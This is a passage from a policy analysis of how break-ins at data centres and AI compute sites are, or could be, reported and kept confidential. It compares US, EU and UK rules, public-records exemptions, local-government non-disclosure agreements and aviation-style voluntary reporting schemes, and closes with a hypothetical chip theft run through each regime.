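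The duty is also limited to the electrical equipment. If someone climbs into an electricity company's substation, the company may have to report the intrusion as suspicious activity by the next business day. If the intruder then gets into the server hall next door, neither DOE-417 nor EOP-004 requires anyone to report that second intrusion, even if the servers were the target.

### Expiry dates and public tables

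The reporting duty in the chemical standards lapsed because its statute had an end date, despite almost unanimous support in one chamber of Congress. CISA lost its authority without lawmakers judging whether the programme still worked, and later lost much of its staff and data. There is a reasonable case for end dates, since they make lawmakers check this, but a permanent statute with a compulsory review every few years would have forced the same debate without the risk of a lapse.

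DOE-417 could lapse too. The White House budget office's approval of the form expires on 31 May 2027, and companies don't have to answer a federal form that lacks a valid approval number. This deadline is much less dangerous than the one that ended the chemical programme, because officials can renew the approval without a vote in Congress. If the form did lapse, electricity companies would still have to report to NERC under EOP-004, whereas inland chemical plants had no other general duty to report once their programme ended.

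The electricity tables are good evidence that a government can publish incidents without identifying the sites. The form's instructions allow the department to release most of the first part. The names of damaged equipment and the description of what happened go in a second part, which has more protection. Michigan has many substations, so an attacker learns very little from the 2019 entry.

This would work less well for AI compute sites. If a state has only one large AI campus, an entry with the state, date and time would identify it. In other states, local news reports could identify the campus. Grouping incidents by region and quarter would reduce this risk, but would make it harder for outsiders to check whether an operator had reported a known event.

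## What may an operator keep confidential, and from whom?

An operator can lawfully keep most details of a break-in from the public, but it can rarely use confidentiality as a reason not to notify an authority when the law requires it. What customers, investors and insurers learn depends on their contracts and on why the operator wants to keep quiet.

### Commercial, security and legal secrecy

Commercial secrecy protects trade secrets, customers' names and the company's reputation. Reputation has the least legal protection, because an embarrassing burglary isn't a trade secret. An operator with no duty to publish can still keep the burglary confidential.

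An operator can reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, such as camera positions, guard shifts or an unrepaired lock, even from most tenants, because a thief could rent a rack to learn them. The case for secrecy about the lock weakens once it is repaired. Investors get less detail too, since a company that reports a cyber incident on Form 8-K can leave out technical information whose disclosure would impede its response.

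The legal grounds for secrecy are police inquiries, classification and legal privilege. The US Attorney General can delay a company's disclosure of a cyber incident on Form 8-K, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. AT&T received one such delay in May 2024 and another in June, then disclosed the theft of its customers' call records in July.

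Legal privilege protects a lawyer's confidential advice but not the underlying facts. A tenant that sues over a stolen drive can demand the door logs, though it may never see the lawyers' memo on who was to blame. Even an investigator's report may not be privileged. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give a report on a hack to customers who were suing it. The bank's law firm had commissioned the report, but the court reasoned that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway.

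| Ground for secrecy | Whom it can shut out | Whom it normally can't |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | The public, competitors, other tenants | Authorities and customers with a right to a report; an insurer asked to pay a claim |
| Security | The public and most tenants; investors, for technical details | Authorities with a right to a report |
| Police inquiry | Customers and investors, usually for a limited time | Other authorities with a right to a report |
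| Privilege | Courts, opponents and most authorities, for legal advice | Anyone entitled to the underlying facts |
| Classification | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Cleared officials who need the information |

### What contracts let a customer find out

In their standard data-protection terms, AWS, Microsoft and Google have long promised to tell customers "without undue delay" about a security breach that exposes, alters or destroys their data. None of the three sets a deadline in hours, and the duty starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach.

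These promises cover hacking better than physical break-ins. Google's terms exclude unsuccessful attempts that don't compromise customer data. AWS's exclusion is narrower, because it doesn't apply if someone gains unauthorised access to equipment or facilities that store the data. Even then, AWS has to notify customers only if the breach affected their data, so it may not have to tell them about an intruder who spends ten minutes beside a rack and leaves no trace. The promises would not cover the theft of the cloud company's own spare chips.

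A large AI developer can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't check how quickly the developer would hear of an intruder.

Confidentiality clauses also limit what customers can pass on. AWS's standard customer agreement has long barred customers from disclosing AWS's confidential information during the contract and for five years afterwards. A customer that learns of a break-in might need permission before warning anyone else. Operators of shared buildings have often promised to keep each tenant's identity secret, so they may be unable to tell one tenant that burglars were after another tenant's cage.

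Most confidentiality clauses allow any disclosure that the law requires. No general law in the United States requires an operator to report a burglary, so that exception may not cover a voluntary report. Federal trade-secret law protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to officials solely to report a suspected crime. Under that law, a guard would not be liable for telling the police in confidence how a thief defeated the locks. That protection doesn't settle a contract dispute between two companies. A court would probably refuse to enforce a clause that hid a crime from the police, but it is much easier to write permission to report crimes into the contract.

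### Agreements with local governments

Companies planning data centres often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before telling them who wants to build. According to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had one. The institute campaigns against these agreements, but local reporters have found the same practice elsewhere:

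- Wisconsin Watch found agreements behind four of seven major projects in Wisconsin. Officials in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people, helped hide Meta's $1 billion project for more than a year.
- In Minnesota, eight cities, two counties and at least one state agency and one school district had signed, according to the Star Tribune.
- Hawkins, in *'A muzzle on elected officials'*, found that dozens of elected officials in Louisiana had signed agreements about large developments, including Amazon and Meta data centres.

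Operators were signing confidentiality agreements with local officials before the AI boom. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that officials in eight cities had signed them with Google, which had also negotiated through shell companies. Such companies can hide the buyer even from the person selling the land. Quartz (2026) describes a landowner who was offered 35 times the 1988 purchase price without being told who was behind the offer.

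None of this reporting describes an agreement that hid a break-in, but the agreements do affect what a community knows before an incident. In North Mankato, Minnesota, one official signed an agreement that barred everyone in the city government from publicly naming the technology company that might use the site. If such an agreement were still in force after the site opened, an official who heard about an explosion there might hesitate to tell residents whose servers were inside. That would depend largely on the agreement's wording, which The Frontier found varied between Oklahoma cities.

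Defenders of secrecy told the Los Angeles Times that an attack on a data centre could wipe out a company's operations, and that even the location was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable argument for keeping a bid quiet while the company is buying land, but a poor one for hiding the location of a finished building, because something that large is hard to hide. Meta's complex in Beaver Dam, for example, will be as big as 12 football fields. Tenants' names are easier to hide, and operators have more reason to hide them because they would help an intruder choose a target.

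A contract with a company does not normally override a state's public-records law, and reporters often discover confidentiality agreements through records requests. Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight in Pennsylvania this way, signed by township, county and state officials. It also reported that an elected official refused to sign one for the energy company Talen and learned only months later that Talen was planning a data centre. Requests can still fail. *‘Out of the conversation’* (Turner, 2026) reports that four of the municipalities hosting nine prominent Pennsylvania projects had signed agreements, but that officials in another stopped responding to the request.

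### When the public asks an agency for a report

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given to the government.

The Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Since 1974, courts had generally asked whether publication would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.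 Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

An incident report from a compute site would often pass the new test, because operators rarely publish such reports. Agencies have also adjusted their procedures. Since November 2025, companies that ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold commercial information no longer have to address competitive harm, according to the agency's *NRC Modernization*.

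The exemption has limits. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a company's business. That case concerned suppliers of execution drugs, but the same reasoning could apply to the bare fact that someone climbed a fence. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may also withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, and it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. An agency might therefore have to release the date and type of an incident while withholding the customer's name and the cost of the damage.

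Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law enforcement, but only where publication could cause particular harms, such as interfering with a case, exposing a confidential source, revealing certain police techniques or endangering someone's life. In 2014 an appeals court let an agency withhold maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Mexican border failed, because an attacker could use the maps. A plan of the guard posts at an AI campus might be exempt for the same reason, but the date of an old burglary probably would not be, at least once the prosecution was over.

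### Four classes of protected information

Congress has also created special classes of security information that agencies must not release on request.

| Class | What it protects | Who can see it | Use to an AI compute site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | Security details of nuclear sites | People who need it and have passed background checks | None |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Chemical sites' security plans and incident records | Authorised people who need it | None; the programme lapsed in 2023 |
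| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | Security information that companies volunteer to CISA | Trained officials and contractors who need it | Potentially broad |
| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information | Details of energy systems that could help an attacker | Officials, and outsiders who show a need and sign an agreement | Limited to energy systems |

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) status is the most useful protection for data-centre operators. The law covers information about actual or threatened attacks, both physical and digital. If an operator volunteers an account of a break-in and properly requests protection, neither federal nor state officials can release it under public-records laws. Nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the operator's consent, if the operator acted in good faith. An official who leaks it can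 go to prison for up to a year.

PCII doesn't make the break-in itself secret. A tenant can still obtain the original video and door logs through a court, and a regulator can use evidence it gathers separately. PCII protects only voluntary submissions, so it wouldn't cover a report that CISA had used its power to demand.

CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, has its own protections for compulsory reports. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and submitting one doesn't waive legal privilege. Courts can't admit the reports as evidence, and regulators generally can't use information obtained solely from a report to punish the company. This arrangement is good for operators, because they can keep most of what they tell CISA confidential from everyone else.

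The older classes suggest ways to limit secrecy. Nuclear rules keep any security weakness confidential at least until the plant corrects it. Officials then assess whether they can release the information without endangering similar plants. The energy class excludes information that only gives a facility's general location, and each designation lasts for up to five years unless officials renew it. According to eCFR, nuclear plants may also divide their incident logs so that most staff can follow trends in failures but only a few can see the vulnerabilities. An AI company could do the same with its records of intruders.

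### Confidentiality in the newer laws

Under NIS2, authorities that share an incident report with other countries must protect the company's security and commercial interests. The directive also says that reporting an incident must not by itself increase a company's liability. The company can still be liable for poor security that allowed a break-in.

Under the British Bill, the public couldn't request the NCSC's copy of an incident report, because the UK's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency. Ofcom is subject to the act but could refuse to release anything the NCSC had supplied. Ofcom would normally have to weigh the company's interests against the public's before withholding information on commercial grounds. The Bill's own limits on disclosure might prevent publication anyway.

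California's SB 53 keeps individual incident reports from the public, but lets the state share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They may redact sensitive passages, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is a better model for incident disclosure than withholding reports entirely, because readers at least know that something is missing.

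### The dispute over Europe's energy figures

The EU's energy reporting rules show how far commercial secrecy can extend. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use to a European database. The European Commission sees every entry and each member state sees those for its own territory, but the public sees only totals. Reported electricity use for 2025 totalled 20.7 terawatt-hours, about as much as Croatia uses, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

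Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, trace the secrecy clause to an industry proposal. They found that the Commission's first draft, from December 2023, provided only for publication in aggregated form. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed an article that would make all data on individual sites confidential, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word in March 2024. The Commission told the reporters that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

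Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons for confidentiality, which Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* quotes at length. Microsoft argued that electricity figures would let competitors see where demand was strongest, and that bandwidth figures would let attackers work out how much traffic they needed to overwhelm a site. The bandwidth argument is specific and plausible, but it doesn't justify hiding a site's annual water use. The Commission relied only on commercial interests and did not invoke the separate exception for public security.

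The legal objection is that the clause covers every figure from every site in advance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that when someone requests environmental information, authorities must weigh secrecy against the public interest case by case. The committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to such information, reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, which had declared whole categories of nuclear data confidential. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the data-centre clause could break EU transparency rules. These precedents make their argument look strong, though no court seems to have ruled on the clause.

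The Commission published revised rules on 21 September 2026 that will give each site a public label from 2027. The labels grade efficiency from A to G, and Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that they leave out actual consumption. Under the thresholds in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a site with 100 megawatts of computing load could use almost 88 million litres of water a year and still get an A, while a 1-megawatt site that used 10 million litres would get a G.

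Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, complained to the Aarhus committee that month. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the new rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). By early December, it seems that no decision on the complaint's admissibility and no successful objection had become public.

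Most incident reports contain no environmental information, so a victory for Lighthouse Reports would not open them to the public. But if sabotage caused pollution, for example from a punctured diesel tank at a data centre in the EU, the operator could not use commercial secrecy to stop an authority from releasing relevant information about the emissions.

### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

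The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will admit more if their admissions stay private. The chemical companies that GAO interviewed valued confidentiality in their dealings with CISA. An operator is also more likely to describe exactly how an intruder got in if potential intruders can't read the description.

The energy database offers some evidence against relying on secrecy alone. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. But even with full confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centres had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of their data reliable. Perhaps fewer would have reported without the confidentiality clause, but the clause did not secure compliance with a legal duty, and enforcement might have done more.

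Secrecy can also protect a careless company from the people who bear the consequences. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations without naming the company, which reporters soon identified as Duke Energy. In 2020 the staff of NERC and its federal regulator decided to stop publishing such penalty notices, because even redacted ones might help attackers. Customers now have no routine way to learn that their electricity company has broken these rules.

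Insurers have more leverage because they can ask questions before they sell a policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misdescribed its login security. The customer agreed to the cancellation. An operator that hides earlier break-ins from an insurer that asks about them could lose its cover in the same way. Neighbours have no contract and can't ask such questions, so they depend on what the authorities publish.

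Operators have the strongest case for keeping details of a weakness confidential while it still exists. They have a much weaker case for hiding that an incident occurred, or that they took six months to repair a door.

### When confidentiality does stop a report

Secrecy rarely excuses a company from notifying an authority. For example, if an event is serious enough, the NRC can order a nuclear plant to give classified details even when the plant has to call over an ordinary telephone line.

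Defence sites are the clearest exception. NIS2 lets member states exempt companies from incident reporting for services they provide exclusively to defence, police or national-security bodies. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the revised energy rules, *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), would also exempt sites used exclusively for defence and civil protection from reporting to the database. Authorities and the public could therefore both lack a record of a hall that trains military AI models, though the defence ministry would presumably hear of a break-in through its contract.

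A promise of confidentiality can also prevent a report when no law requires one. An American operator that finds an intruder in a commercial hall may have promised its tenant confidentiality and have no legal duty that overrides the promise. If its lawyers advise it to wait, the police, CISA and the other tenants may never hear about the intruder.

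## Can operators share incidents without naming the site?

An operator can usually explain how an intruder got in without revealing which site it was, as long as many other sites fit the same description. This is much harder for very large AI campuses, because there are so few of them. Aviation has the longest experience with this kind of reporting, and the data-centre industry has tried to copy its approach.

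### How the aviation schemes work

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

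The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a reporting programme in May 1975. Within a year it had handed the reports over to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends it in, with their name and address on a separate strip.
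2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, NASA can send a warning, without identifying details, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event, and may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
4. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the strip to the reporter as proof of submission, and destroys the original.
5. The most useful reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter passes on lessons from some of them.

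The reports are confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA briefly knows who sent each one. This lets an analyst ask the reporter questions, but it also means that reporters have to trust NASA. NASA says the scheme has never exposed a reporter's identity.

Reporters also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not normally impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. Pilots lose this protection if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

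Federal regulation 14 CFR 91.25 excludes crimes and accidents from the scheme entirely. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy it for physical security, because most physical security incidents are crimes. A data-centre version could still collect the mistakes that let a thief in, such as a propped door, a dismissed alarm or a badge that nobody cancelled, but it would have to leave the theft itself to the police. The operator would also need to keep its own evidence, because a scheme that destroys its original reports cannot help an investigator later.

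Britain's equivalent, CHIRP, is a charity. The aviation regulator fully funds its aviation programme, which had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff in 2024, helped by boards of volunteer experts, according to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024). Staff take up a concern with a company or the regulator only if the reporter agrees, and only after removing identifying details. In the year to March 2025, CHIRP accepted 477 aviation reports and took up 69 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). Airport security staff can use the programme, but they and ground handlers together sent only six reports that year.

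| Year | Reports to ASRS | Aviation reports accepted by CHIRP (year starting in April) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 107,879 | 769 |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 160 |
| 2021 | 85,541 | 282 |
| 2022 | 95,509 | 647 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 489 |

ASRS has grown since then. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total.

### What exists for data centres

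The Data Centre Incident Reporting Network (DCIRN) is the closest copy of the aviation schemes. Vertiv's *Improving Operational Reliability via the Data Center Incident Reporting Network DCIRN*, a blog post from an equipment maker, says the UK Data Centre Interest Group, a non-profit, founded it on the aviation model. Mission Critical's *Writing on the Edge DCIRN Attracts Discerning Data Center Professionals* says the network dates from 2017 and became a separate non-profit in 2020. Data-centre managers and administrators voluntarily send in reports, which the network anonymises and publishes free of charge.

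DCIRN was designed to find faults. Its founders hoped that data from enough buildings would reveal patterns not visible in a single incident, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Can Data Center Outage Database Prevent Data Center Outages*. A manager could perhaps use it to report a break-in, but descriptions of the network focus on reliability and safety. DCIRN does not seem to publish the number of reports it holds, and it is unclear how active it still is.

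The Uptime Institute's database of abnormal incidents is older and probably much larger. Members contribute to it in confidence, and it held more than 2,000 records in October 2021, according to the British data-centre company Kao Data (2021). ASRS received about that many reports in an average week of 2023. The comparison is a little unfair, because ASRS takes reports from individuals across an industry, and several people may report the same event. Still, 2,000 records over 27 years is about 75 a year, which is few for an industry with thousands of sites.

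Uptime's database covers physical security, but Ascierto and Traver wrote that the institute did not routinely track hacking. The institute also sells advice to operators, so it can use what it learns without publishing the reports. This helps its clients more than it helps regulators or a site's neighbours.

The Energy Incident Register works in almost the opposite way. Its editors write public entries from press reports and other open sources, and readers can also submit incidents. It covers many kinds of energy site and has separate lists for data centres and for theft and arson. It also names companies. Its entry *Suspected deliberate fire at Areti electrical cabin in Rome* (2026) gives the street, the owner and the approximate time of a fire on 18 November, and records that investigators found the door had been forced. The entry relies on one local news story. Paying subscribers get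 fuller records, with fields such as the root cause and the failed part.

In October 2026, DCD based the headline of *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* (2026) on the register's figures. The register listed eight such incidents for 2024, 20 for 2025 and 19 for 2026 by then, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло более чем* (2026), a Russian report on the figures. The register listed 93 since 2010, 47 of them from 2024 or later.

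By the time ServerNews published its article on 14 October, the total had risen to 174. There is still a recent rise, but only three of the 81 added incidents were from 2024 or later, so the share from those years fell from 51% to 29%. The editors had not yet found most of the older incidents when they made the earlier count. Part of the recent rise may also come from growing press interest and a growing number of data centres, and a count of incidents cannot separate these from a higher risk at each site.

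The figures are a poor guide to security. The updated list includes two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine attacked in October, alongside ordinary battery and generator fires, but a quiet burglary would not appear on it.

### Centres for companies in one industry

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are membership groups for companies in the same industry. American industries began setting them up after a presidential directive in 1998. When a member reports a threat, the centre warns the others, and the member can often choose to hide its name from them. Many centres mark each warning with a colour that shows how widely members may share it, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

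An ISAC suits an urgent warning better than ASRS does. If a gang is using forged work orders to get into server halls, other operators need to know immediately what the forms look like, but the gang could read a public newsletter too. The electricity industry's ISAC already handles gunfire, theft and intrusion, so ISACs can cover physical incidents as well as hacking. Data-centre companies can use the information technology industry's ISAC, but it does not seem to publish a count of physical incidents at their sites.

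The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a separate centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share "AI-security threat information" across critical infrastructure. The proposal is in a section on cybersecurity and does not mention break-ins at compute sites, but its wording is broad enough for the department to include them. It is unclear whether the centre had opened by early December 2026.

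An operator might hesitate to admit a mistake to a centre led by Homeland Security, even with a promise of confidentiality, because the department includes CISA, which will enforce the federal law on reporting cyber incidents. The FAA dealt with a similar problem by having NASA receive its reports, and the government could similarly let a non-profit receive reports from data centres.

### When the description gives the site away

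In 2023 NASA warned Los Angeles International Airport that crews could misread the markings on part of its tarmac. The airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA could name the airport in its warning without revealing who complained, because so many pilots use it. A data centre usually has one operator, so naming the site would identify the company.

Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide which site it was. "A data centre in Singapore" could be any of about 70 sites. If the operator adds that the site has at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment, about 47 remain. If the operator also mentions an outage that bank customers noticed on a particular day, only one may remain.

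The usual answer is to make the details vaguer, as in this invented case:

| | Operator's file | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:40 on Sunday 8 March 2026 | A night in the first half of 2026 |
| Place | One of two AI campuses in its state | A large data centre in North America |
| Method | Badge of a cleaner who had left nine days earlier | A former contractor's badge, still active |
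| Reached | Racks holding a developer's newest model | A tenant's equipment |
| Correction | Contractor now reports departures the same day | Cancel badges on the day a contractor's employee leaves |

Other operators can still learn the lesson about badges from an anonymised report, but the public can't tell from it how serious the incident was. The details can also be too vague to help an engineer. According to the FAA, the Aviation Safety Reporting System left the make and model of the aircraft out of its database until 1995, which must have made some mechanical problems harder to trace.

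Vague descriptions are less likely to hide a site's identity from insiders. A rival that lost a bid for the same tenant, or a guard who used to work there, may recognise the site from the method alone. For the biggest campuses, it would probably be better to send the full account to a small group of members and publish only the recommendation, perhaps a year later and together with similar cases.

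Individual reporters can also be identified without being named. If only two guards were on shift, their employer will know that one of them reported an open door. CHIRP asks reporters for permission before it contacts a company, which protects the guard, but the door may stay open if the guard refuses.

### Why the totals mislead

None of these schemes can show how often break-ins happen, because people choose whether to report. The FAA acknowledges that ASRS has the same limitation and advises against using its reports to measure trends or how common different problems are. NASA does not check most of the reports, and workers differ in how much they know about the scheme and what they hope to gain from it.

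CHIRP's recent figures show how hard it is to interpret the number of reports a scheme receives. By 2023, reports to ASRS had almost returned to their pre-pandemic level, but reports to CHIRP had not, and its reports from flight crew then fell from 98 to 52 in one year. This could mean that flying had become safer, that pilots were using other channels, or that they had lost faith in reporting. CHIRP's staff did not know whether to be "concerned or reassured". The year before, they had noticed that people tend to hold back reports during pay negotiations, for reasons unrelated to safety.

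The FAA argues, convincingly, that voluntary reports are still very good at identifying hazards. In 1974, one published account of the earlier near miss might have saved the TWA flight, even without anyone knowing how many other crews had made the same mistake. One operator's account of a forged work order could be just as useful to other operators, but it would not help a government decide whether break-ins are becoming more common.

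### What an operator gains by reporting

DCD's *The DCIRN Panel* (2019) described covering up failures as common practice among data-centre companies, often in a misguided attempt to protect their reputations. It noted that non-disclosure agreements normally kept root-cause findings secret.

DCIRN's supporters had a legal answer to the agreements. According to The Energyst, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland and others advised that a report is not confidential information if nobody can work out which site or companies it concerns. This is reasonable for an ordinary site in a crowded market, but it depends on a third party being unable to "put two and two together", so it is weakest for the largest AI campuses. A contract may also define confidential information more broadly, and an American court might read it differently.

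Rivalry need not stop companies from sharing incidents. CHIRP's maritime programme received 980 internal reports from companies in the year to March 2025, more than three times the 300 it received from individuals. Having a neutral recipient seems to have made some competing shipping companies comfortable enough to share their internal reports. But these reports were about safety, and a data centre's customer may be less forgiving of an intruder near its servers than a shipping customer is of a near miss at sea.

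A bigger weakness is that data-centre schemes offer little in return for a report. A pilot who reports to ASRS may avoid a fine or a suspension. An American operator usually faces no federal fine for a badly guarded door, so a regulator has no penalty to waive. And because DCIRN publishes its reports free of charge, a company that never contributes can learn as much from them as one that does. Uptime and the ISACs can reserve their information for members, but a member can still read all of it without contributing.

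## Should AI compute sites have a reporting duty of their own?

A narrow reporting duty would probably be worth having in the United States, where an operator can discover that burglars have opened its servers and have no legal duty to tell anyone. The case is weaker in the EU, which already has such a duty for most rented data halls.

### One burglary under each set of rules

At 02:00 on a Tuesday, a guard finds a forced door in a hall that an AI developer rents. Someone has opened two servers and taken three AI chips. The developer stores a model's encrypted weights there. Nobody is hurt, and the servers hold no personal data. The operator telephones the developer at 08:00.

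The table treats the British Bill and CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents, as if they were already in force. The nuclear row applies the deadlines for American nuclear plants to the hall.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline | Unknown fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, general federal law | Nobody has to tell anyone | None | None |
| US, CIRCIA | Developer tells CISA; operator probably doesn't have to | 08:00 Friday, if the developer has reason to believe the incident qualifies by 08:00 Tuesday | Did the intruder reach the developer's system, or only its hardware? |
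| US, cleared contractors | Operator tells the FBI | Promptly, in writing | Does the operator have a clearance? Was this possible espionage or ordinary theft? |
| US, FedRAMP | Cloud supplier tells CISA, the affected agencies and FedRAMP | 03:00 Tuesday | Are the servers part of an approved federal system? |
| US, Form 8-K | Listed company tells investors | Four business days after it judges the incident material | Did anyone copy readable weights? |
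| California, and New York from 2027 | Developer tells the state, but only after an injury | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Has anyone used a stolen copy to hurt people? |
| Contract, in any country | Operator tells developer | Set by the contract | Does the contract count this as an incident? |
| EU, NIS2 | Operator tells its national authority | 02:00 Wednesday, 02:00 Friday, then a final report within a month | None, on a plain reading |
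| EU, NIS2 | Operator tells developer | Without undue delay | Is the burglary likely to harm the operator's service? |
| EU, Code of Practice | Developer tells the AI Office | 08:00 Sunday | Did the developer sign the Code? Does it reasonably suspect that someone took the weights? |
| UK Bill | Operator tells Ofcom and the NCSC, then affected customers | 02:00 Wednesday and 02:00 Friday; customers after that | Could the impact have been significant? |
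| Singapore | Operator may have to tell IMDA | Not yet set | Who owns the servers? Will the final rules cover opening one? |
| Nuclear-style rule | Operator telephones the regulator, then writes a report | 06:00 Tuesday, or 03:00 if chips or weights count as protected material; report within 60 days | Did the intruder take, or try to take, protected material? |

Much of the doubt is about whether the intruder could read the weights, which depends on whether either server was running and where the developer kept the decryption key. A spy might take a few chips to make the visit look like an ordinary theft, so the missing chips don't rule out spying. The developer's logs might show whether the intruder could read the weights, but in the United States, normally only a contract would require the operator to tell the developer about the intrusion.

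Three chips are worth too little to trigger reporting rules based on financial loss. If each server cost $280,000, as in the American smuggling case, and held eight chips, three chips would be worth at most about $105,000. That is well below the EU's €500,000 threshold and would be immaterial to the shareholders of a large cloud company.

Under the nuclear rule, the operator would call in a report first and correct any errors later. Most of the American rules in the table instead require the operator or developer to establish what happened before it can know whether it must report.

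### Who has proposed reporting, and who only protection

In June 2026, the American Security Project made the clearest proposal for a reporting duty. It wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector, and the Department of Homeland Security to apply CIRCIA's reporting requirements to them. The sector would include only sites above the threshold in a 2025 executive order on building permits, which is more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The think tank cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024, though this doesn't show that break-ins have increased.

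The proposal has a serious gap. CIRCIA covers only incidents that affect an information system, so the operator in the hypothetical burglary would probably still not have to report it to CISA.

Congress discussed a separate sector on 29 April 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats* (2026), the hearing was to examine whether the department had the authority, resources and structure to defend communications and IT systems. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's chairman, said it was unclear which agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Three of the four witnesses favoured some form of separate treatment:

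- Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group, saw a benefit in a coordinating council for data centres.
- Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, suggested a sector that combined data centres with cloud companies.
- Samuel Visner, who chairs the space industry's information-sharing centre, agreed that data centres needed protection as critical infrastructure.

Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's information-sharing centre, took no position but said data centres were already part of discussions on critical infrastructure.

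These proposals concern organisation and protection. In written testimony, Montgomery (2026) asked Congress to require CISA to explain where data centres fit within the existing sectors, which would produce an assessment rather than incident reports. Britain's experience suggests that creating a new sector would not be enough to get operators to report either. CyberScoop noted that the UK already treats data centres as a critical sector of their own, but operators there are still waiting for the Bill that would require them to report.

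Two think-tank articles from autumn 2026 also concentrate on protection. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October, argues that data centres are hard to defend because they are large, cannot move and depend on closely integrated systems. He doubts that AWS or its rivals can reasonably assure customers in the Gulf that the disruption of March 2026 will not recur. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rajic (2026) urges policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure behind daily life. Some former officials, industry insiders and lawyers also discussed protection, telling Bloomberg Government that companies should perhaps bring data-centre security closer to that of nuclear plants.

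Sharing information about incidents has more support than a legal duty to report them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements to AI security, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for a company that sells AI security services, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could bring it business. Incident sharing is not among the examples they give, so its ranking is perhaps less suspect than some of the others. The panel was small, though, and considered AI security in general rather than burglaries.

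### Why an AI treaty would need to know about thefts

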